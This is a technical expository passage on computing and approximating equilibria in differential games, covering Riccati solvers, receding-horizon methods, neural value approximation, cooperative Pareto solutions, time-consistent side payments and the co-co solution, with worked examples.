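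### Approximate equilibria and approximate solutions

Most practical methods look for something weaker than a solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equations. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. In a local equilibrium, no player gains by deviating slightly, although a large deviation might help.

A small ε does not mean that the rules are close to the solution of the equations. In the tug-of-war game, adding a ripple of one millionth with wavenumber 28 to the slopes of both rewards changes the rewards themselves, and therefore the payoffs, by at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. The equilibrium rules for the rippled game are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game with ε = 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. But with 0.4 units of time to go, the rippled efforts differ from 1 and −1 by about 0.07.

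An engineer who only needs reasonable rules for a robot may be satisfied with either pair, since no player could gain noticeably by departing from it. This is a bigger problem for an economist who wants to predict what the players will do, because many different predictions remain possible even when ε is tiny.

### Solving the Riccati equations

Even linear-quadratic games can have several equilibria. Let dx/dt = x + u1 + u2, and let player i minimise the integral of (0.36x² + u_i²)/2 over all future time. Without control, the state moves away from zero. With the rules u_i = −K_i x, the Riccati equations have three solutions that stabilise it. In one, K1 = K2 = 0.81. In the other two, one player's gain is 1.8 and the other's is 0.2. From x(0) = 1, each player's cost is 0.41 in the symmetric equilibrium. In the other two, the cost is 0.9 for the player with the larger gain and 0.1 for the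 other player.

The solution a computer finds depends on the algorithm and its starting point. In policy iteration, the computer fixes all the rules, calculates one player's cost under them, improves that player's rule, and moves on to the next player. Near the symmetric equilibrium of the example, a full round multiplies a small error by about 1.7, so the method moves away from that equilibrium. Near the other two equilibria, the factor is 0.36, so the method converges. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) gives a general condition for convergence. If the iteration shrinks small errors around an equilibrium, it converges from starting rules close enough to that equilibrium.

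Iterative solvers therefore benefit from a good starting point. Varga, Kiss and Schwung (2026), in *An α-potential linear approximation for feedback Nash equilibria in linear–quadratic differential games*, construct one from a simpler game whose equilibrium requires solving only one ordinary Riccati equation. They then linearise the coupled equations around this solution and solve the linear system for a correction to each player's rule. In 10,000 randomly generated two-player games, starting from the corrected rules reduced the average number of iterations for three standard solvers.

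### Repeated linear-quadratic approximation

For games with nonlinear dynamics or other costs, a common method solves a sequence of linear-quadratic games:

1. Guess controls for all players and compute the path that follows.
2. Along this path, replace the dynamics by their linear approximation and the costs by their quadratic approximation.
3. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game backward with the Riccati equations, which gives each player a linear rule around the path.
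4. Apply these rules from the starting state, usually changing the controls only part of the way, to get a new path.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the path stops changing.

*More Information Is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen et al., 2025) notes that such methods can find only approximate local equilibria. The rules are useful close to the final path, but the method does not produce value functions for the rest of the state space. The method is fast, however. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire et al., 2023) cites a linear-quadratic method that updates its equilibrium 20 times per second during play.

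The approximation is also insensitive to ripples. The ripple of one millionth with wavenumber 28 changes the curvature of the rewards by at most 0.000028. Because the method uses only slopes and curvatures along its path, it would return almost the same rules with or without the ripple, but the ripple would substantially change the solution of the full equations early in a game of length 1.

Outside linear-quadratic games, feedback equilibria are generally much harder to compute than open-loop ones. Gupta and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games in discrete time, with nonlinear dynamics and costs, the path of any local feedback equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium, and vice versa. The conditions for a feedback equilibrium normally include a multiplier that accounts for the opponent's reactions. In a zero-sum game this multiplier is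 zero, because a small change in the opponent's control has no first-order effect on either payoff. One can therefore look for candidate paths with the easier open-loop methods, although a path that satisfies the first-order conditions is not necessarily an equilibrium.

### Re-solving the game during play

Model predictive control repeatedly solves a finite-horizon game as play proceeds, usually an open-loop one. It does not generally lead to the feedback equilibrium, even when the horizon is long. According to *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, if the method's rules for linear-quadratic games converge to stable rules as the horizon grows, those limiting rules give the infinite-horizon open-loop equilibrium.

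Suppose dx/dt = u1 + u2, and each player minimises the integral of (x² + u_i²)/2 over all future time. If the players continually re-solve an open-loop game with horizon H and no terminal cost, they follow the rule u_i = −Kx with K = tanh(√2 H)/√2. If they re-solve a feedback game instead, K = tanh(√3 H)/√3.

| Horizon H | K from open-loop games | K from feedback games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.404 |
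| 1 | 0.628 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.576 |
| Limit | 0.707 | 0.577 |

The feedback equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game is K = 0.577. Re-solved open-loop games match this value at horizon H = 0.81 and exceed it at longer horizons, so extending the horizon beyond 0.81 makes the result worse.

The 2026 paper on model predictive control uses this dependence by tuning the horizon and terminal costs of the short games to fit the feedback game's Riccati equations. The terminal costs are necessary because the horizon is a single number, which cannot match every entry of the rules when there are several state variables. The search may stop at a local minimum, and the rules it finds may not keep the system stable, so the user has to check stability afterwards.

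With one state variable, the paper's bound on the distance from the feedback equilibrium's path is

|x(0)| · Δ · (e^(−λ′t) − e^(−λt))/(λ − λ′),

where λ and λ′ are the rates at which the state decays under the approximate and the equilibrium rules, and Δ measures the difference between the rules. In the example with a very long horizon, λ = 1.41, λ′ = 1.15 and Δ = 0.26. The bound is exact there, and the error peaks at 7.4% of the starting distance. Evaluating the bound requires the true feedback rules, so it helps in judging the method only on games that one can already solve.

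Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, re-solve feedback games in discrete time, allowing each player a different horizon. Under certain conditions on the game's constants, the resulting feedback rules stabilise the system, and every player's cost approaches its cost in a feedback equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game, with the gap shrinking geometrically as the shortest horizon grows. In the example above, each additional unit of horizon reduces the error in K by a factor of about 32.

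Re-solving does not even guarantee that the system stays stable. In *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games*, Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026) add a filter that changes the players' controls as little as possible while forcing a quadratic measure of the state's distance from rest to decrease. For games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, shared limits on the controls and a strong monotonicity condition, they prove that a suitable filter always exists and that the state converges to rest exponentially fast. The filter leaves the controls unchanged when they already reduce the measure by the required amount. With the filter, the players' strategies are an approximate equilibrium of the short-horizon game, and the most a player could gain by deviating also shrinks exponentially during play.

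### Neural approximation of value functions

A grid with 100 points in each direction has a hundred million points for four state variables and 10⁴⁸ for twenty-four. Neural networks, which are flexible functions with many adjustable weights, avoid the grid. A separate network represents each player's value function. The computer picks random times and states, measures how far the networks are from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equations and the terminal conditions there, and adjusts the weights to reduce these errors, called residuals.

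Random sampling works poorly when values jump, as they do when players must avoid a collision, because the networks can satisfy the equations at every sampled point and still miss the jump. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper tests several remedies on vehicle and drone games with 5, 9 and 13 state variables. The best one also trains the networks on complete solutions computed from Pontryagin's conditions, including some that pass close to the jumps. The slow computation is finished before the networks are used, so they can supply controls 500 times per second.

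Their tests also show that a network can steer players unsafely even when its errors in the value function are small. A player's control depends on the slope of the value function, and a small error in the value can come with a large error in the slope. For example, a sinusoidal error with amplitude 0.01 and a period of 0.1 units of the state changes the slope by up to 0.63. Training on the slopes as well as the values improved safety.

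Pontryagin's conditions describe open-loop equilibria, so in a game such as the steering game, where feedback players do worse, a network trained on open-loop solutions would learn the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues defend training on open-loop solutions by checking that the open-loop, grid and network values were similar in their test cases. The method is better justified in zero-sum games, where the two kinds of equilibrium are closely related. In *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (2026), a network trained on open-loop solutions of a pursuit game performed almost identically to the optimal strategies.

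Each of these networks solves one game. In *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) train a single model to produce value functions for a family of games whose players have different preferences, and test it with 9 and 13 state variables.

Adams, Cullen and Alpcan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games*, add a guarantee. In each round, they compute every player's best control from the current slopes, hold these controls fixed, and train the networks on the equations that result. They also add a second-derivative term, as noise would, and reduce it towards zero. If the residual in player i's Hamilton-Jacobi equation is at most δ everywhere and the mismatch with the terminal condition is at most η, then player i can gain at most

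ε_i = 2T(δ + νM) + 2η

by deviating. Here T is the length of the game, ν is the remaining strength of the added term, and M is the largest size of the sum of the value's second derivatives. The proof follows the verification argument for exact solutions and keeps track of the errors. It needs no unique solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equations, so it remains valid when they are ill-posed.

Adams and colleagues compute the worst-case residuals with software that bounds a network's output and derivatives over a whole region. Their first test is a zero-sum pursuit game of length 10 with a known solution. The bounds guarantee that the computed value is within 0.66 of the true value and that neither player can gain more than 1.3 by changing strategy. The guarantee for the value uses the comparison principle, so it applies only to zero-sum games.

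In the second test, three pursuers chase one evader in a game with 24 state variables. The guaranteed limit on a player's gain from deviating is about 22, while an estimate based on the average training error is 0.059. The paper treats the low estimate as confirming that the approximation is good, but an average over sampled points does not limit what a player could gain by steering into a region where the error is large. The game's costs are quadratic, so if it has a quadratic equilibrium, solving coupled Riccati equations with 300 coefficients per player would provide an independent check.

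Two other claims in the paper depend on assumptions that ill-posed games may not satisfy. The proof that training reaches any desired accuracy in finite time assumes that the worst-case residuals become small. The claim that the solutions converge as the added term vanishes relies on the theory of a single Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For coupled equations with opposed players, Bressan and Shen found waves whose length shrinks as the term vanishes but whose amplitude does not. The bound on a player's gain from deviating does not depend on either claim, so the method can certify an ε-Nash equilibrium but not a solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi system.

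## Pareto optima and partly cooperative solutions

The equations for feedback Nash equilibria are unstable because each player's rule responds to the other's. If the players choose their controls together, these reactions disappear and the game becomes a control problem with one decision-maker. The players must still agree on how to share the result and make sure that both keep to the agreement.

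### Full cooperation

Suppose the players jointly maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs,

θJ1 + (1 − θ)J2,

where the weight θ lies between 0 and 1. The result is a Pareto optimum, because any change that helped one player without harming the other would increase the sum. Let W(t, x) be the largest weighted sum they can still obtain. It satisfies

∂W/∂t + max over u1 and u2 of { ∂W/∂x · f − θL1 − (1 − θ)L2 } = 0,

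with W(T, x) = θψ1(x) + (1 − θ)ψ2(x). This is a single Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so it has a unique and stable viscosity solution.

In the steering game with equal weights, each player's effort is chosen to reduce both players' losses, so u_i = −2x(1). Starting from x(0) = 1, the final state satisfies x(1) = 1 − 4x(1), so x(1) = 0.2. Each player uses −0.4 throughout and has a cost of 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, compared with 0.111 in the open-loop Nash equilibrium and 0.125 in the feedback one. In the tug-of-war game with equal weights, the terminal rewards cancel and only the effort costs remain. Neither player pulls, the payoffs are x and −x, and each player avoids the effort cost of 1/2 that pulling would incur over the whole game.

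The equation makes the weighted sum stable, but not each player's share of it. Suppose player 1 receives x(1) if the final state is positive, player 2 receives −x(1) if it is negative, and the effort costs are as before. From x(0) = 0, the players get a total of 1 whether they each push up at rate 1 or each push down at rate 1. Player 1 gets 3/2 and player 2 gets −1/2 if they push up, and these payoffs are reversed if they push down. An arbitrarily small change in the rewards can therefore switch the plan from one direction to the other.

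### Weights and side payments

Most games have many Pareto optima, and the players have to choose one. In the steering game, weights of 4/7 for player 1 and 3/7 for player 2 give controls of about −0.344 and −0.459 and costs of 0.079 and 0.125. In the tug-of-war game, if player 1's payoff has weight 2/3, player 2 pulls upward at rate 1, against player 2's own interest, while player 1 pulls at only 1/2.

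Engwerda and Reddy warn in *A Positioning of Cooperative Differential Games* that reading the weights as the players' relative importance can be misleading. Evenly spaced weights usually do not give evenly spaced outcomes, and a weighted sum may have no optimum even though the game has Pareto optima. In their example, the final state x(1) can be any number, and the players' costs are x(1) and −x(1)³/3. Every outcome is Pareto optimal, because lowering one cost raises the other. But with any positive weights, the weighted cost falls without limit as x(1) grows, so minimizing it finds none of these outcomes. If the costs are convex functions of the controls, as in the steering game, weighted sums give all the Pareto optima.

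Bargaining theory offers ways to choose among Pareto optima. It starts from the disagreement point, the payoffs the players expect if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which is distinct from the Nash equilibrium, maximises the product of the players' gains over this point. The egalitarian solution gives them equal gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most that each player could gain without making the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

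The choice is simpler if one player can pay the other and both value money equally. They should then maximise the sum of their payoffs, since under any plan with a smaller sum, both could gain by switching to the maximum and sharing the extra money. They still have to agree on how much to pay and when. Engwerda and Reddy list payment at the start, at the end, on fixed dates or continuously as possibilities.

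### Why an agreed plan may not last

By Bellman's principle, if the players re-solve their joint problem later with the same weights, they get the rest of the same plan. The rest of a Pareto-optimal plan is also Pareto optimal from the state it has reached. If another continuation were better for one player and no worse for the other, the players could have included it in the original plan. Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, describes the set of Pareto optima as time-consistent. The argument assumes that payoffs add up over time and that the players compare only plans for the rest of the game. Chistyakov gives a counterexample to the general claim, so it needs some conditions.

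Even when the argument applies, switching from one Pareto optimum to another partway through can produce a path that is not Pareto optimal. Suppose the players use equal weights in the steering game until t = 1/2 and then change to 4/7 and 3/7. Player 1's control goes from −0.4 to about −0.345 and player 2's from −0.4 to about −0.460. The whole path is not Pareto optimal, even though each half is, because both players could have reached the same final state with less effort by using their average controls throughout. Petrosyan calls a solution strongly time-consistent if such switches are harmless, and notes that Pareto optima lack this property.

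A player may also regret an agreement that was attractive at the start. In *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, Petrosyan and Yeung compare each player's remaining payoff under the plan with the Nash equilibrium payoff from the current state. In the steering game with weights 4/7 and 3/7, player 2's cost is 0.1247 at the start, slightly less than the 0.125 of the feedback equilibrium. But from about t = 0.18 onwards, player 2 would do better if both players switched to the feedback equilibrium. At t = 1/2, player 2's remaining cost is 0.0720 under the plan and 0.0716 in the feedback equilibrium. The remaining game is symmetric, so if the players bargained again at that point, player 2 would have no reason to accept a smaller weight. Alain Haurie pointed out in 1976 that the Nash bargaining solution has the same problem, because the disagreement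 point changes with the state.

Petrosyan and Yeung's remedy is to change the timing of the payoffs. Let V_i be player i's Nash equilibrium payoff and G_i the gain that the agreement offers player i at the start. The schedule ensures that at every time t player i can still expect

V_i(t, x(t)) + G_i (T − t)/T.

Since G_i is not negative, this is never less than the Nash payoff. Each player's total is the same as before, but the payments need not balance at every moment. In the example above, by t = 1/2 the two players together have paid about 0.001 more than their efforts have cost, and somebody has to hold this money until later.

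Petrosyan's slides show how such payments work in a game where four players decide in turn whether to cooperate. If all cooperate, each receives 3, but a player who refuses can secure 5. The schedule therefore makes the others pay each player who cooperates. When their turns come, the four players can still expect 6.75, 5.42, 7.50 and 7.75, so none wants to refuse. Player 4 has to pay 6 before their own turn and ends with a total of only 1.75, so the arrangement works only if something forces player 4 to make those early payments.

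Using the feedback Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point also brings back the ill-posedness that cooperation was meant to avoid. Petrosyan and Yeung assume that there is one Nash equilibrium or that the players have selected one, but if its equations are ill-posed, nobody can reliably calculate V_i or the payments. Petrosyan's slides instead use the payoff that a player can guarantee against a hostile opponent, which is stable because it is the value of a zero-sum game.

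### Cooperating at each instant

Bressan and Shen propose a weaker form of cooperation, which needs no side payments and no plan for the whole game. At each instant, the players choose a Pareto optimum of the instantaneous game that leads to the feedback Nash equations. In the dynamics of the two running examples, that game has the payoffs

Y_i = p_i(u1 + u2) − u_i²/2,

where p_i is the slope of player i's value function. The Nash controls are u_i = p_i. Maximising rY1 + Y2, where r > 0 is the relative weight on player 1, gives

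u1 = p1 + p2/r and u2 = r p1 + p2.

Each player now also considers how a push affects the other player. Bressan and Shen choose r so that both players gain equally over the instantaneous Nash equilibrium. If the slopes have the same size, r = 1. In the steering game, this again gives the fully cooperative solution, with a cost of 0.10 each. In the tug-of-war game, it gives zero effort and the payoffs x and −x.

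The value functions satisfy ∂V_i/∂t + Y_i = 0, and we can apply the test for real eigenvalues to this system. A small change in the slopes p_i affects Y1 and Y2 directly, through the movement of the state, and indirectly, through the change in the controls. If the state moves at speed v = u1 + u2, a change in p_i directly changes Y_i by v times as much. Since the controls maximise rY1 + Y2, the indirect effect cannot change that sum to first order, so player 2 loses r times what player 1 gains indirectly.

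Let α and β be the indirect effects on Y1 of a unit change in p1 and p2. The matrix then has the rows

(v + α, β) and (−rα, v − rβ).

It is v times the identity plus the matrix with rows (α, β) and (−rα, −rβ), which has rank one because its second row is a multiple of its first. The eigenvalues are

v and v + α − rβ,

and both are always real. The same argument works in every direction when there are several state variables.

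The system is therefore always weakly hyperbolic, but it can lack the full set of eigenvectors needed for hyperbolicity. When α = rβ ≠ 0, the two eigenvalues coincide and there is only one independent eigenvector. With equal gains and nonzero slopes, this happens exactly when p2 = −p1, as in the tug-of-war game. There v = 0 and the matrix has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (−1/2, −1/2). A ripple of wavenumber k in player 1's slope then grows by a factor of about ks/2 when the time to go is s. With k = 28 and s = 1, a ripple of size one millionth becomes about 14 millionths, whereas the linearised Nash equations amplify it to 1.4 million. The factor still grows without limit as the ripples get shorter, but the error in the slopes stays small if the errors in the rewards and their first two derivatives are small.

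With one state variable, the general theory of hyperbolic systems shows that solutions exist and are stable where the two speeds differ. Bressan and Shen say it is unclear whether a solution exists even for a short time if the terminal slopes cross a curve where the speeds coincide. In the tug-of-war game, a small nonlinear change in the rewards usually makes the slopes cross such a curve, the line p2 = −p1. With several state variables, Bressan and Shen prove only that the eigenvalues are real. Bressan expects partly cooperative solutions to avoid the "wild instabilities" of Nash solutions, but that does not prove that solutions exist.

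### Why selfish players might cooperate

At any instant, each player would still gain by returning to the Nash control. If p1 = p2 = 1, the Nash controls are 1 and the Pareto controls are 2.

| Controls (u1, u2) | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | 2.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to cooperate. The mathematician Stephen Smale showed that when players repeat such a game, simple rules based on past results can lead them to cooperate without communicating. Bressan and Shen adapt these rules to continuous time. The slopes stay fixed, and player 1 changes u1 gradually, at a rate that depends on the current controls:

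- If player 1 is getting less than the Nash payoff, u1 moves back towards the Nash control.
- If player 2 is getting more than the Pareto payoff, u1 also moves back towards the Nash control.
- If player 1 is getting more than the Nash payoff, and has achieved at least as large a share of the possible improvement as player 2, u1 moves towards the Pareto control. It also does so when both have achieved equal shares between 0 and 1.

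Player 2 uses the corresponding rule. Bressan and Shen prove that if both controls start strictly between their Nash and Pareto levels, they converge to the Pareto optimum. The Nash equilibrium is also a resting point, so players who start exactly there never begin to cooperate.

A player can exploit an opponent who follows these rules. In the example, suppose both controls have reached 2 and player 2 drops at once to 1. Player 2's payoff jumps from 2 to 2.5, then declines as player 1 retreats, and returns to 2 when u1 = 1.5. Player 2 then raises its control back to 2, which lowers its payoff to 1.5. Player 1, who is doing well again, gradually goes back to 2, and player 2 can repeat the cycle. If u1 moves at a constant speed in each direction, player 2 averages 2.25 while player 1 retreats and 1.75 while player 1 returns. If the retreat takes three times as long as the return, player 2 averages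 2.125 over the cycle, compared with 2 from cooperating.

Player 1 should therefore punish quickly and forgive slowly. Bressan and Shen add the condition

du1/dt ≤ c (Y2ᴾ − Y2),

where Y2ᴾ is player 2's Pareto payoff and c is a positive constant. When player 2 is getting too much, u1 must fall at least at the rate given by the right-hand side. When player 2 is getting too little, u1 cannot rise faster than this rate. Rearranging the condition and integrating from 0 to T gives

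∫ (Y2 − Y2ᴾ) dt ≤ (u1(0) − u1(T))/c.

Since u1 stays between its Nash and Pareto levels, the right-hand side is bounded, and player 2's average gain from cheating goes to zero as T grows. The April 2004 preprint swaps the players' indices in this proof, but its condition still gives the inequality shown here. The condition applies to a player whose Pareto control is above the Nash control. In the tug-of-war game, player 1 instead cooperates by lowering u1 from 1 to 0, so the left side must be −du1/dt.

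The rules of the game do not determine which outcome is fair. If the players aim at different Pareto optima, neither can get a higher average payoff than the other considers fair, and the outcome may be close to the Nash equilibrium.

The extension to the differential game is heuristic. Over a short interval the slopes hardly change, so if the players react much faster than the slopes change, they have time to reach the instantaneous Pareto optimum. Making all reactions 1/ε times faster also multiplies the possible gain from cheating during the interval by ε. But Bressan and Shen do not prove that the resulting rules are an equilibrium of the whole game, in which a player can also influence the slopes by moving the state. The rules also require each player to know the other's current payoff, and therefore the other's control and slope, while a feedback Nash player only needs to observe the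 state.

### The co-co solution

The cooperative-competitive solution, or co-co solution for short, combines full cooperation with side payments and uses a zero-sum game to determine the payments. Any two payoffs Φ_A and Φ_B are the sum and the difference of

(Φ_A + Φ_B)/2 and (Φ_A − Φ_B)/2.

The players have a common interest in making the half-sum of their payoffs large. The half-difference, which is half of A's payoff minus B's, defines a zero-sum game, because A wants it to be large and B wants it to be small. Let S be the maximum of the half-sum and D the value of this zero-sum game, with random choices if necessary. The co-co solution gives A the amount S + D and B the amount S − D. To reach these amounts, the players carry out a plan that maximises their total payoff and divide it with a side payment.

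Bressan illustrates this with a game in which each player has two choices. The cells show A's payoff and then B's.

| | B chooses b1 | B chooses b2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses a1 | 2, 2 | 3, 9 |
| A chooses a2 | 9, 3 | 5, 1 |

The largest total payoff is 12, so S = 6. In the zero-sum game, A's best choice is a2 and B's is b2, which gives D = (5 − 1)/2 = 2. A should therefore receive S + D = 8 and B should receive S − D = 4. They can achieve this by choosing a1 and b2, with B paying A 5, or a2 and b1, with A paying B 1.

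For a differential game, Bressan applies this solution at every step and lets the step length go to zero. The sum V₊ = V1 + V2 satisfies the equation for full cooperation with equal weights, without the factors of 1/2. The difference V₋ = V1 − V2 satisfies the Isaacs equation of a zero-sum game with terminal reward ψ1 − ψ2 and running cost L1 − L2. We can solve the two equations separately. Under the usual assumptions, each has a unique and stable viscosity solution, so small changes in the rewards change V1 and V2 only slightly.

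For the dynamics and effort costs of the running examples, the equations are the same as in the zero-sum version of the tug-of-war game:

∂V₊/∂t + (∂V₊/∂x)² = 0 and ∂V₋/∂t = 0.

In the tug-of-war game, V₊ = 0 and V₋ = 2x, so the cooperative payoffs are x and −x. Neither player pulls, and there is no side payment. The Nash payoffs are x − (1 − t)/2 and −x − (1 − t)/2, so cooperation raises each player's payoff by half the remaining time. In the steering game, V₋ = 0 and each player's cost is 0.10, again without a side payment.

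In the game where the players are equally willing to push up or down, each player's co-co payoff at the start is 1/2. If they push up, player 1 pays player 2 at rate 1 throughout the game, and if they push down, player 2 pays player 1 at that rate. With these side payments, a tiny change in the rewards can still reverse the direction of the push and the payments, but it hardly affects the payoffs. Because the division applies from every time and state, the players would reach the same agreement if they bargained again later under the same rule.

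The co-co solution and the equal-gains rule can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the terminal rewards are x(T) and 0.1x(T), so the slopes are 1 and 0.1. The table shows the players' controls and the payoff each gains per unit of time.

| Solution | u1 | u2 | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Nash | 1 | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.105 |
| Pareto with equal improvements | 1.54 | 0.28 | 0.637 | 0.142 |
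| Co-co | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.605 | 0.605 |

In the co-co solution, player 1 pays player 2 at a rate of 0.99. The players' total payoff is much larger than without payments, but almost all the improvement goes to player 2, who could otherwise threaten to lower the state.

### The price of stability

Unlike a Nash equilibrium, these cooperative solutions are not self-enforcing. If the players in the tug-of-war game agree not to pull, either can gain 1/2 over the whole game by pulling at rate 1, while the other loses 1. In the steering game, if player 2 keeps to −0.4, player 1 can lower their cost from 0.10 to 0.09 by switching to −0.3, which raises player 2's cost to 0.125.

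Engwerda and Reddy therefore assume that cooperative agreements are binding. A court or a regulator may be able to enforce a contract between two firms, but no binding agreement is possible between a missile and an aircraft. Threats can replace a contract if the players can detect deviations. If the threat is to return to the feedback Nash equilibrium, its strength depends on payoffs that may be impossible to calculate reliably. Punishments based on zero-sum games avoid this problem but may not be credible.

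The co-co solution also requires the players to accept how it divides the total payoff. In Bressan's two-by-two game, a2 and b1 already form a Nash equilibrium with the largest possible total, giving A 9 and B 3. Under the co-co solution, A pays B 1 because B could reduce A's lead by choosing b2, although B would lose 2. If A doubts that B would carry out this threat, A has no reason to pay.
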